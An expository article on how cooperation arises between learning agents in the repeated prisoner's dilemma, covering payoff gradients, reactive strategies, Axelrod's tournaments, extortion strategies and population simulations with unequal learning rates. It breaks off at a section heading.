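# How cooperation emerges when learning agents train against each other in repeated social dilemmas

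## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means for agents to learn together

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher score in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Biologists and economists have long used the game to study how cooperation can last among self-interested individuals. Machine learning researchers use it to study what happens when two programs learn at the same time, each from its own rewards. Most such pairs end up defecting against each other, but some move to cooperation, occasionally after a long stretch in which nothing seems to change.

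### The game and its payoffs

In one round, each player picks cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R; if both defect, each gets the punishment P. A lone defector gets the temptation T and leaves the lone cooperator with the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, defecting is better whatever the other player does, because T beats R against a cooperator and P beats S against a defector. Two players who reason this way both end up with P, although both could have had R. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better than mutual cooperation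 by taking turns exploiting each other.

A simpler version, the donation game, has only two parameters. A player who cooperates incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0 (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*).

Papers use different payoffs, which makes their results awkward to compare. For example, a reward of −1 in one experiment and of 3 in another can both mean full cooperation. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) uses the most common table, with T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses 0, −1, −2 and −3. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026)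 uses a donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. The last two games are equivalent, since doubling every payoff in the donation game and then subtracting 2 gives the table of Foerster and colleagues. The 5, 3, 1, 0 table can't be turned into a donation game by rescaling or shifting its payoffs.

When the game repeats, a player needs a way to combine payoffs from different rounds. One way is to discount future payoffs, multiplying each by a number γ slightly below 1 for every round of delay (Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96). John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that a fixed discount is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. The other way is to let the game run forever and take the average payoff per round.

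### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far, but most work on learning restricts it to the last round. Such a memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the last round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first). Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against a memory-one player, because some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores. Their proof takes both strategies as given and does not address which strategies arise. In evolutionary simulations, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised the average rate of cooperation, provided that players tracked the order of the co-player's moves rather than only counting them.

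Reactive strategies are simpler still, because they depend only on the co-player's last move. They have two parameters, the probability p of cooperating after the co-player cooperated (reciprocity) and the probability q of cooperating after it defected (forgiveness). The difference r = p − q is the player's responsiveness. It is 1 for a player who always copies the co-player's last move and 0 for one who is equally likely to cooperate whatever the co-player did.

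The best-known strategies look like this when written as probabilities of cooperating:

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion (one example) | any | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

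The first three strategies are reactive and can be written as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, q). Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last action after the good payoffs R and T and switches after the bad payoffs S and P. It therefore cooperates after mutual defection and defects after successfully exploiting the other player. It is not reactive because its next action also depends on its own last move.

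The first move usually has no effect on long-run averages, so authors omit it. Two exact tit-for-tat players are an exception, because they keep copying each other's opening moves. Wolfe and Plotkin avoid the problem by keeping every probability a small distance ε away from 0 and 1, which amounts to assuming that players occasionally make mistakes.

### Why defection and cooperation are both stable

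In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who cooperates against a co-player who always defects loses 1 and gains nothing, in that round or later. The best reply is to defect in every round, for a total payoff of 0. Two players who always defect are therefore in equilibrium.

If the co-player instead plays tit-for-tat, cooperating still lowers a player's payoff by 1 now, but it raises the payoff by 2 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today. This is true in every round, so the best reply is to always cooperate. A player who does so earns 1 per round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A player who always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and one who alternates, starting with defection, earns a discounted total of about 5.8. No deviation beats 10, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium as well. This holds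 whenever γb is at least c.

The same reasoning applies to co-players who respond only partly. One act of cooperation raises the chance that a reactive co-player cooperates next time by r, so without discounting, the act benefits the player overall when rb exceeds c. It follows that a reactive strategy can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium when p = 1 and q is no larger than 1 − c/b, the condition given by Glynatsi and colleagues. If c/b is one half, a player can forgive up to half of all defections without making exploitation worthwhile.

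The repeated game has many other equilibria besides these two. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player more than it could secure alone, is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium analysis therefore doesn't determine where a pair of learners will end up. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) describes this difficulty as equilibrium selection. Learners may settle on mutual defection even when mutual tit-for-tat was also available and better for both.

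### Axelrod's tournaments

An older way to choose among strategies was to let them compete. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and matched every program against every other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won the first tournament against 14 entries and the second against 63. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties. It never defected first, it retaliated at once, it returned to cooperation as soon as the other side did, it did not try to outscore its co-player, and it was easy to understand.

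Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat with rules for escaping mutual defection, won most of the rest, so the original tournament might have had a different winner by chance.

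Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the other entrants. Those in the second tournament knew that it had won the first, and many wrote programs to resemble it or to get along with it; players cooperated in 75% of all moves. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of it in tenth place. Tit-for-tat handles such errors badly because, after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern, whereas a generous player soon cooperates again. In a tournament of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth, and optimisation algorithms had produced eleven of the top sixteen.

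So the best strategy depends on the other players' strategies. This seriously complicates learning, because the other agents' strategies change as they learn too. The programs entered in Axelrod's tournaments could adapt their moves during a match, but nobody rewrote them between matches.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson brought the other side's learning into the picture, and the result surprised people who thought they knew this game well. They found memory-one strategies with which a player X can force a fixed relation between the two average scores, whatever the co-player Y does:

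X's score − P = χ × (Y's score − P)

With an extortion factor χ of 3, X gains three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff, P, as Y does. Press and Dyson derived this with determinants, but a shorter argument gives the idea. After each outcome, X's chance of cooperating next differs by some amount from X's last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting). Over a long match these differences must average zero, since X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. X can choose the four probabilities so that the difference after each outcome is proportional to (X's payoff − P) − χ × (Y's payoff − P). That combination of payoffs must then average zero too, whatever Y does.

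The extortion strategy in the table above does this for χ = 3 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Y's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73. If Y defects instead, Y's payoff falls to 1.

Press and Dyson simulated a learner that improves its own score step by step against an extortioner with χ = 5, in ten runs that differed in how easily the learner could change each of its probabilities. Every run ended with the learner cooperating fully and scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They had numerical evidence, but no proof, that this must always happen. An extortioner loses its advantage if the other player also extorts, because the two relations can then hold together only when both players score P. When Knight and colleagues added the entrants from an earlier tournament, which included strategies of this family, those strategies were scattered across the ranking, with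 a generous variant in first place.

### Two agents that learn at once

The learner in that simulation was climbing a gradient. Write an agent's policy as a list of parameters θ, which may be the five probabilities themselves or the weights of a neural network that produces them. The gradient of the agent's payoff is the direction in which a small change of θ raises that payoff fastest. In gradient ascent, the agent repeatedly takes a small step in that direction:

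new θ₁ = θ₁ + η × (gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁, at the current θ₁ and θ₂)

Here V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The second agent updates θ₂ in the same way, using V₂. In a simultaneous update, both agents compute their steps from the same pair of policies, then apply them. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that follows this rule a naive learner, because it improves its own payoff as if the co-player's policy would not change. In their experiments with sampled play, the agents play a large batch of matches with fixed policies before each update.

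The co-player's policy changes as it learns, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose again that c/b is one half, and that the co-player has reciprocity 1 and forgiveness 0.2. Its responsiveness is 0.8, so the best reply is to cooperate. If learning then raises the co-player's forgiveness to 0.7, its responsiveness falls to 0.3 and the best reply is to defect. If the co-player's policy were fixed, small steps up the payoff gradient would never lower the agent's payoff. When both agents take such steps at once, both can end up worse off than when they started.

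Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent's actions also become part of the experience its co-player learns from, and so affect how the co-player later behaves. Opponent shaping makes use of this influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *Cooperative Agents* explains that the agent seeks a best response to the other's learning algorithm "rather than to the opponent policy".

The natural way to follow such a process is to plot the learners' parameters. Two reactive learners have four parameters between them and two memory-one learners have ten, so the pair's state is a point in four- or ten-dimensional space. The path of that point during training is the parameter trajectory. The set of starting points from which learning leads to a given end state is that state's basin of attraction. Under a deterministic rule, equilibrium selection depends only on which basin the pair starts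 in. The basins can change with the learning rule and learning rate even when the game and its equilibria stay the same. If the updates involve chance, the same starting point can lead to different end states.

Rewards are much less informative about agents' strategies than parameters are. Two players who always defect earn P in every round, and so do two tit-for-tat players who both opened with defection. If one player cooperated once, an always-defecting partner would keep defecting, while a tit-for-tat partner would cooperate in the next round. Parameters can therefore change a lot, moving from always defecting towards tit-for-tat, while the reward curve stays flat.

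### Three kinds of change under one name

Researchers speak of cooperation emerging in at least three situations. In the first, behavior changes within a match. Borufsen's program can pull a co-player out of a run of mutual defection without changing its own rule. A neural network can do something similar by in-context learning, adapting to the history it has observed while its weights stay fixed.

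In the second, the policies themselves change over training. The agents play, update and play again, and a pair that used to defect from the first move comes to cooperate.

The third is a change in a population, where successful strategies spread because others imitate them or because the individuals using them have more offspring. No individual has to work out a better strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin recount two well-known results. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, imitating populations usually came to defect unconditionally, though occasionally tit-for-tat became established and made it possible for generous tit-for-tat to follow. When Lorens Imhof and Nowak added mutation, populations cycled between cooperative and uncooperative phases indefinitely. An imitator can switch to a very different strategy, but only one that somebody already plays, whereas a gradient learner makes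 a small change to its own strategy and may reach one that nobody has tried. The two settings overlap when every member of a population is a gradient learner.

When agents adapt within a match and also train between matches, a rising cooperation rate could come from either process or both. Freezing the policies and letting them play again helps to separate the two. If the agents now cooperate from the first move, that cooperation is a product of training. If cooperation has to build up again in every match, it also depends on adaptation during play.

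## Two selfish learners following their own payoff gradients

The simplest pair to study, two naive learners with reactive strategies, usually ends up in mutual defection. Each learner becomes more cooperative only if its co-player is responsive enough, and from most starting points neither player is responsive enough.

### The gradient and its threshold

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which the two players cooperate in the long run. In the donation game, player 1's average payoff is then V₁ = b·x₂ − c·x₁. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and q₂ + r₂ after a cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂·x₁, and likewise x₁ = q₁ + r₁·x₂. Solving the two equations together gives the payoff formula in Wolfe and Plotkin:

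V₁ = [b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

Its derivatives with respect to player 1's own reciprocity and forgiveness are:

∂V₁/∂p₁ = (b·r₂ − c)(q₁r₂ + q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

∂V₁/∂q₁ = (b·r₂ − c)(1 − q₂ − p₁r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

Both derivatives contain the factor b·r₂ − c because substituting the expression for x₂ into player 1's payoff gives V₁ = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁. While player 2's policy stays fixed, player 1 can change only x₁, so the sign of b·r₂ − c determines both its best reply and the direction of its gradient. Raising either p₁ or q₁ raises x₁, so the two derivatives have the same sign. They are positive if player 2's responsiveness r₂ exceeds c/b and negative if it is lower. If r₂ equals c/b, nothing player 1 does affects its own payoff.

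Player 1's own policy does not affect that sign, so even a learner that reciprocates almost perfectly will move towards defection if its co-player's responsiveness is below c/b.

The other factors determine how a step divides between reciprocity and forgiveness. Player 1 uses p₁ only after player 2 has cooperated, which happens in a fraction x₂ of rounds, and uses q₁ in the rest, so the derivatives with respect to p₁ and q₁ are in the ratio x₂ to 1 − x₂. Against a co-player that nearly always defects, a learner quickly loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity.

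A learner with only one parameter, the overall probability of cooperating, has p = q and a responsiveness of zero. Two such learners each have a gradient of −c, whatever their current cooperation rates, so both end up always defecting. They need at least one more parameter for cooperation to be possible.

### Identical players

Suppose b = 1 and c = 0.5, so the threshold is one half, and both players start from the same policy. If they also share a learning rate, their policies stay identical by symmetry.

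| Starting policy (p, q) | Responsiveness | b·r − c | Cooperation rate | Derivative for p | Derivative for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.50 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.43 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For the first pair, both derivatives have a numerator of 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054 and a denominator of (1 − 0.64)² ≈ 0.13. Both players become more reciprocal and more forgiving, at first at the same rate. The second pair becomes less reciprocal and less forgiving, and its forgiveness falls faster. The third pair starts by cooperating with probability 0.5 in every round. Its responsiveness is zero, so it also moves towards defection, as would any pair whose untrained policies ignore what the co-player did.

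This is hard to predict from the initial rewards. The first and third pairs start with exactly the same reward, 0.25 per round, but go in opposite directions. The second pair starts with 0.21.

For identical players, the ratio of the two derivatives is q to 1 − p, so (1 − p)² + q² stays constant during learning. The pair moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat, the point (1, 0). The first pair starts 0.14 away from tit-for-tat and ends at (1, 0.14), a generous tit-for-tat that cooperates fully. The second pair starts 0.5 away and ends at (0.5, 0). Two players with that policy sometimes fail to return cooperation and never forgive a defection, so eventually both defect permanently.

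If both players share a starting policy drawn at random from the whole square, the gradient points towards cooperation in one eighth of cases. If they follow the circles to their ends, about 11% of starting points lead to full cooperation and 80% to full defection. In the remaining cases, the players stop where their responsiveness is exactly c/b and cooperate in fewer than half of all rounds. This outcome depends on the players being identical. If they differ slightly, the gap between their levels of responsiveness widens and they move away from this point.

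Even this smooth process can produce a pause and then a quick rise. Two identical players starting at (0.66, 0.01) cooperate in only 3% of rounds, but their responsiveness is 0.65, which is above the threshold, so cooperation rises. By the time they cooperate in about half of rounds, their responsiveness has dropped to about 0.52, barely above the threshold, and their parameters change at a fourteenth of the initial speed. Responsiveness then recovers, and the pair moves faster again towards full cooperation.

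### Players who start out different

Two separate learners rarely start from the same policy. Suppose player 1 starts at (0.9, 0.1) and player 2 at (0.6, 0.3). Player 2 is unresponsive, so the derivatives for player 1's p and q are negative, at −0.11 and −0.15. Player 1 is responsive, so player 2's derivatives are positive, at +0.18 and +0.22. Player 1, the better reciprocator, therefore begins to defect more, while player 2 begins to cooperate more.

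The arrangement doesn't last. Player 1's forgiveness soon reaches zero, but its reciprocity keeps falling. When its responsiveness drops below one half, player 2 also reverses direction. Player 1 now rarely cooperates, so player 2 loses forgiveness much faster than reciprocity and becomes responsive enough to make player 1 cooperate again for a while. But by then player 1's reciprocity is too low to keep player 2 cooperating. Both players end up defecting, after each has exploited the other in turn.

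If the two starting policies are independent random draws, each player's responsiveness exceeds one half with probability 1/8. Both gradients therefore point towards cooperation in one case in 64, and both point towards defection in 49 cases in 64. Lowering c/b to 0.1 changes these shares to about 16% and 35%.

Cooperation is also fragile once a pair has reached it. If players occasionally make mistakes, they still sometimes forgive, and they gain by forgiving more as long as the co-player's responsiveness exceeds c/b. Forgiveness therefore rises to about 1 − c/b, where responsiveness has fallen to that threshold. If forgiveness rises slightly further, defecting yields the higher payoff again. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a rise is irreversible in a population whose members share a learning rate, although populations with unequal learning rates can recover. They also added small random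 noise to the updates of an isolated pair, and the pair still ended in mutual defection.

### Adaptive dynamics

Biologists knew this threshold long before machine learning researchers took up the game. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out the payoffs, the best replies and the direction of evolution for reactive strategies in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990). Their method, adaptive dynamics, starts from a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Mutants with slightly different strategies appear, and a mutant takes over if it scores more against the residents than the residents score against each other. For very small mutations, the population moves in the direction of the payoff gradient, with the resident strategy as the co-player:

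dp/dt = ∂V₁/∂p₁ and dq/dt = ∂V₁/∂q₁, both taken at p₁ = p₂ = p and q₁ = q₂ = q

Two identical naive learners taking small steps follow the same equation as a process that replaces individuals. The learners change their policies instead, but any result about one path also holds for the other.

*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) summarises the outcome for b = 1 using a "cooperative region", the set of strategies with r > c. Both p and q rise inside this region and fall outside it, and no path crosses its boundary. The attracting end points on the edge of the square are the strategies (p, 0) with p ≤ c, which include always defect, and the strategies (1, q) with 0 < q ≤ 1 − c, which are forms of generous tit-for-tat.

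For a general prisoner's dilemma, the lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give the optimal level of forgiveness as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The threshold is unusually simple in the donation game because both expressions equal 1 − c/b. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the optimum is one third.

The no-crossing result depends on small steps, which are the only kind a gradient learner takes. LaPorte and Nowak also studied a process in which a mutant can have any strategy at all. Outside the cooperative region, a mutant succeeds if two copies of it cooperate with each other less often than two residents do. Some strategies close to tit-for-tat meet this condition, because two players with almost no forgiveness rarely cooperate. Such a mutant can carry the population across the threshold, and from there more cooperative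 strategies succeed. In this process, among strategies with p > q, cooperation becomes more common than defection when b/c exceeds 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

With memory-one policies, which also depend on the player's own last move, the picture is less tidy. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, followed the equation from 6,561 evenly spaced starting points with c/b at 0.1:

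| Where the path ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (always cooperating after CC) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (never cooperating after DD) | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| Interior equilibria | 387 | 6% |

The third group is large partly because the method stopped each path as soon as any of the four probabilities reached 0 or 1. A learner that clips its probabilities would continue along the boundary, and some of those paths would presumably reach cooperation or defection. Every interior equilibrium in the last group is an equalizer, a strategy that fixes the co-player's payoff regardless of what the co-player does. In the reactive case, these are the strategies with r = c/b.

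LaPorte and colleagues also found that small-step learning can sustain cooperation with policies that are not Nash equilibria. A different policy may exploit them, but every small change towards it lowers the payoff, so a gradient learner doesn't reach it. Unlike with reactive strategies, the cooperation rate need not move steadily in one direction. The team followed several paths through policies that depend only on how many players cooperated in the last round. On one of these, cooperation rose from zero to an intermediate level, fell back, then rose to 100%, so a dip in the rewards would not have meant that the pair was returning to defection.

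*Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) later extended the mathematics to longer memories, and *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2026) extended it to players who take turns rather than moving at the same time.

### Actor-critic learners and three stable outcomes

So far the learners have known the payoff formula and the co-player's policy. An actor-critic learner has to estimate what its actions are worth from experience. One part of it, the critic, keeps a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Another part, the actor, holds the policy X(s, a), the probability of choosing that action. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed pairs of such learners in games where the players' actions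 also change the state of the environment. After each round, the critic moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α_Q × [reward + γ·V(next state) − Q(s, a)]

V is the average of the Q-values in a state under the current policy. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with higher values:

new X(s, a) ∝ X(s, a) × exp{α_X × [Q(s, a) − λ·log X(s, a)]}

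The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The term with λ (η in the original notation) is entropy regularisation, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices random. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, and both learn slowly compared with the pace of play, the average motion of the policy is:

dX(s, a)/dt = α_X·X(s, a)·[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + α_X·λ·X(s, a)·[−log X(s, a) − H(s)]

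H(s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of its randomness. The first term increases the probability of actions that are better than average, and the second pulls the policy back towards even odds. With two actions, the equation becomes much simpler in terms of z, the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. With time measured in units of the actor's learning rate:

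dz/dt = D − λ·z

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. These learners are still naive, because the critic evaluates each action as if the co-player's policy were fixed. They differ from the payoff-gradient learners in one important way. The actor updates its policy in every state after each round, including states the players rarely visit, whereas a payoff gradient barely changes the response to a rare event.

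In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the prisoner's dilemma has a prosperous state with benefit b₁ and a degraded state with a smaller benefit b₂. Mutual cooperation leads to the prosperous state, and any defection leads to the degraded one. Without exploration (λ = 0), there are three possible stable outcomes:

| Outcome | Behaviour | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in both states | Always |
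| Grim trigger | Cooperate in the prosperous state, defect in the degraded one | γ·b₁ > c |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in both states | γ·(b₁ − b₂) > c |

Grim trigger normally means cooperating until the co-player defects and then defecting forever. The players here behave that way because one defection takes them to the degraded state, where both keep defecting. In the prosperous state, defecting earns b₁ once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns b₁ − c in every round, worth (b₁ − c)/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperating is therefore worth more exactly when γ·b₁ > c, which has the same form as b·r > c, with the discount factor in place of responsiveness.

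Always cooperate is stable only because of the environment. In the degraded state, a player who cooperates gives up c now for the chance to return to the better state in the next round, so the difference between b₁ and b₂ must be large enough. If b₁ = b₂, the state only records whether both players cooperated last time. The game is then an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a restricted memory-one policy, where the three-way result doesn't hold because only always defect and grim trigger can be stable.

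Exploration changes the basins by pushing players who nearly always defect back towards cooperating, since z is then a large negative number and −λ·z is positive. If defecting were worth 1 more than cooperating, a player would settle at cooperating about 12% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 34% with λ = 1.5. Once both players cooperate that often, they sometimes reach the prosperous state, which raises the value of cooperating and can turn D positive.

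The revised paper tests this in a modified version of the game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. At λ = 0.5, the cooperative basin covers about half of the policy space. At λ = 1.5, every starting point in the interior leads to cooperation, and the defecting outcome disappears. Stronger exploration undermines cooperation because the policies become too random. The cooperative outcome includes some defection whenever λ is above zero.

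It is debatable whether selfishness alone produces cooperation here. At λ = 1.5, the actor's objective gives a policy that cooperates or defects with equal probability a bonus of 1.5 × log 2, or 1.04, slightly more than the payoff a learner gives up by cooperating. The learners ignore each other's payoffs, but they are rewarded for acting randomly as well as for their own payoffs. Private incentives take over once cooperation is common enough that cooperating raises a learner's own payoff.

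### What the average motion leaves out

Equations like these describe the average of a random learning process, but actual learners choose actions by chance and estimate values from limited samples. Geng and colleagues compared simulations with their equations in a two-state version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without exploration, the simulations closely matched the equations for discount factors of 0 and 0.5. At 0.95 they diverged because small random errors grew exponentially. Shifting the starting point in the equations by 0.001 caused a similar divergence.

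In the prisoner's dilemma, the average equations mainly leave out movement between basins of attraction. They describe a deterministic path, which stays at a stable outcome once it settles there, so they can't account for a pair that defects steadily for a long time and then begins to cooperate. In a real pair, a run of lucky or unlucky samples can push the learners across the boundary between basins. The equations don't give the probability of such a crossing or the expected time until it happens.

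Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) that random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%, for learners with one round of memory. But Wolfe and Plotkin's noisy pair still defected, so the effect of noise evidently depends on the learning rule and the policies available to it.

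Meylahn and Schafer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, used the learners' average motion to derive a boundary between conditions in which defection dominates over time and conditions in which it doesn't. Even in extensive simulations of learners that occasionally act at random, the boundary strongly predicted when defection would fail to dominate.

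## A population of selfish learners with different learning rates

Pairs of naive learners usually end in mutual defection, but a large population of them can reach lasting cooperation if they learn at different rates. In simulations by Wolfe and Plotkin, agents with reactive strategies ended up always defecting when they all had the same learning rate, but reached generous tit-for-tat when their rates differed. The agents were otherwise the same.

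### The experiment

The main simulations had 2,500 agents playing the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, so cooperating was worthwhile only against co-players with a responsiveness above one half. Each agent's starting reciprocity p and forgiveness q were random numbers between 0.001 and 0.999. These limits also applied during learning and amount to an error rate ε of 0.001.

At each learning step, every agent played the repeated game against every other agent and against a copy of itself. All agents then updated at once:

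new (p, q) = (p, q) + η × (payoff gradient, averaged over all co-players)

If a step took p or q past a limit, the agent stopped at the limit. In one condition, every agent had a learning rate η of 0.2. In the other, each agent had its own fixed rate, drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average was still about 0.2. After this random start, the simulation was deterministic.

Two agents who always defect earn 0.0005 per round, because of occasional errors. Two who play generous tit-for-tat earn 0.499, almost as much as two who always cooperate (0.4995). A version of the model with an infinite population produced the same two outcomes.

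### Forgiveness collapses first

Both populations initially moved towards defection. When strategies are spread evenly over the square, the average responsiveness is zero, and the gradient lowers both reciprocity and forgiveness for every agent, even one that plays tit-for-tat. Reciprocity decreases between half and twice as fast as forgiveness, depending on the agent's strategy. For an agent at the centre of the square, one step lowers each probability by 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.2 and by 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01.

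As more agents defect, the direction of learning changes as it does for a learner paired with a defector. In a population that always defects, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. An agent loses only slightly more than 0.001 of its reciprocity before its forgiveness reaches the minimum.

Slow learners keep their reciprocity because they have hardly changed by the time defection is common, and from then on they lose almost nothing but forgiveness. Fast learners descend early, when losing forgiveness also means losing a lot of reciprocity. Among defectors, an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes up to 200 steps to lose all its forgiveness, while one with a rate of 0.39 takes at most six.

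By the time every agent had reached minimum forgiveness, the equal-rate population had the higher average reciprocity, but only the unequal-rate population went on to cooperate. That population contained more agents who always defected, but its most reciprocal agents were more reciprocal than any in the equal-rate population.

### Why a few reciprocal agents matter

Wolfe and Plotkin call the next stage the transient unforgiving state. All agents have q = ε, so they differ only in reciprocity. Let s be a co-player's responsiveness, which here is p − ε, and let s₁ be the agent's own. The gradient for the agent's reciprocity is then:

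G(s₁) = ε × average over co-players of (b·s − c)(1 + s) / (1 − s₁·s)²

The factor ε makes this stage slow. Because of the denominator, a small number of highly reciprocal agents can have a large effect on each other. Two such agents rarely start cooperating, but once they do, they continue for many rounds. For an agent with a responsiveness of 0.9, a co-player with the same responsiveness contributes about +21 to the average, before multiplying by ε, and a co-player who always defects contributes −0.5, so one reciprocal co-player outweighs 42 defectors. For an agent who always defects, the same reciprocal co-player contributes only 0.76 and outweighs just one defector.

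To test whether unequal learning rates were still needed in the unforgiving state, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the rates as soon as a population entered it. The population that had started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a single rate, provided that rate was low enough. Switching the other population from equal to unequal rates didn't stop it from ending up always defecting. Unequal rates therefore mattered before the unforgiving state began, when they determined which levels of reciprocity survived.

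The distribution of reciprocity at that moment is therefore the best predictor of the outcome. Current rewards predict it poorly because agents rarely cooperate while forgiveness is at its minimum. Even two agents with a responsiveness of 0.9 cooperate in only 1% of rounds.

### What can be proved from the distribution

Theorem 1 in the paper gives one condition that guarantees defection and another that guarantees tit-for-tat under a restriction. Both use the quantity A(s) = (b·s − c)(1 + s), which is positive for co-players with a responsiveness above c/b and negative for those below it. Three averages over the whole population follow from it:

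- P is the average of A(s), counting agents with s below c/b as zero.
- Q is the average of −A(s), counting agents with s above c/b as zero.
- U is the average of A(s) for agents below c/b and of A(s)/(1 − L·s)² for the rest, where L = 1 − 2ε is the largest possible responsiveness.

If U is negative, the population reaches always defect in a finite number of steps. U is a sum over co-players in which each contribution takes the value most favourable to cooperation that it could have for any agent, so if U is negative, every agent's reciprocity falls. The gradient for forgiveness is then also negative, so all agents stay at minimum forgiveness. Lower reciprocity reduces U further, so the same argument applies at the next step. This half of the theorem holds for the full dynamics with any mixture of learning rates.

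If P > Q, the population reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps, as long as forgiveness stays at its minimum. An agent who always defects has gradient ε(P − Q). More reciprocal agents give more weight to responsive co-players, so when this gradient is positive, every other agent's gradient is at least as large. All agents therefore become more reciprocal, which raises P − Q further.

In the actual model, however, forgiveness doesn't stay at its minimum. On the way to tit-for-tat, every agent's responsiveness eventually exceeds c/b, after which forgiveness rises. The second half of the theorem therefore doesn't prove that the population reaches generous tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin expect that populations satisfying the condition will usually reach it, but they have not formally analyzed many agents moving in both dimensions.

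The two conditions are also far apart. In a population where some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, P exceeds Q only if at least slightly more than a third play tit-for-tat. U is negative only if fewer than about one in 125,000 do, so a single tit-for-tat player among 2,500 agents makes it positive.

Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered the unforgiving state. The equal-rate population had a negative U by step 1,900, which made its eventual defection certain. The decline was slow, because an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 loses only about 0.0001 of its reciprocity per step among defectors, so a reciprocity of 0.5 takes about 5,000 steps to disappear. The unequal-rate population began to forgive before P exceeded Q, so the theorem never guaranteed its cooperation, even under the restriction.

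### Slow movement, then fast

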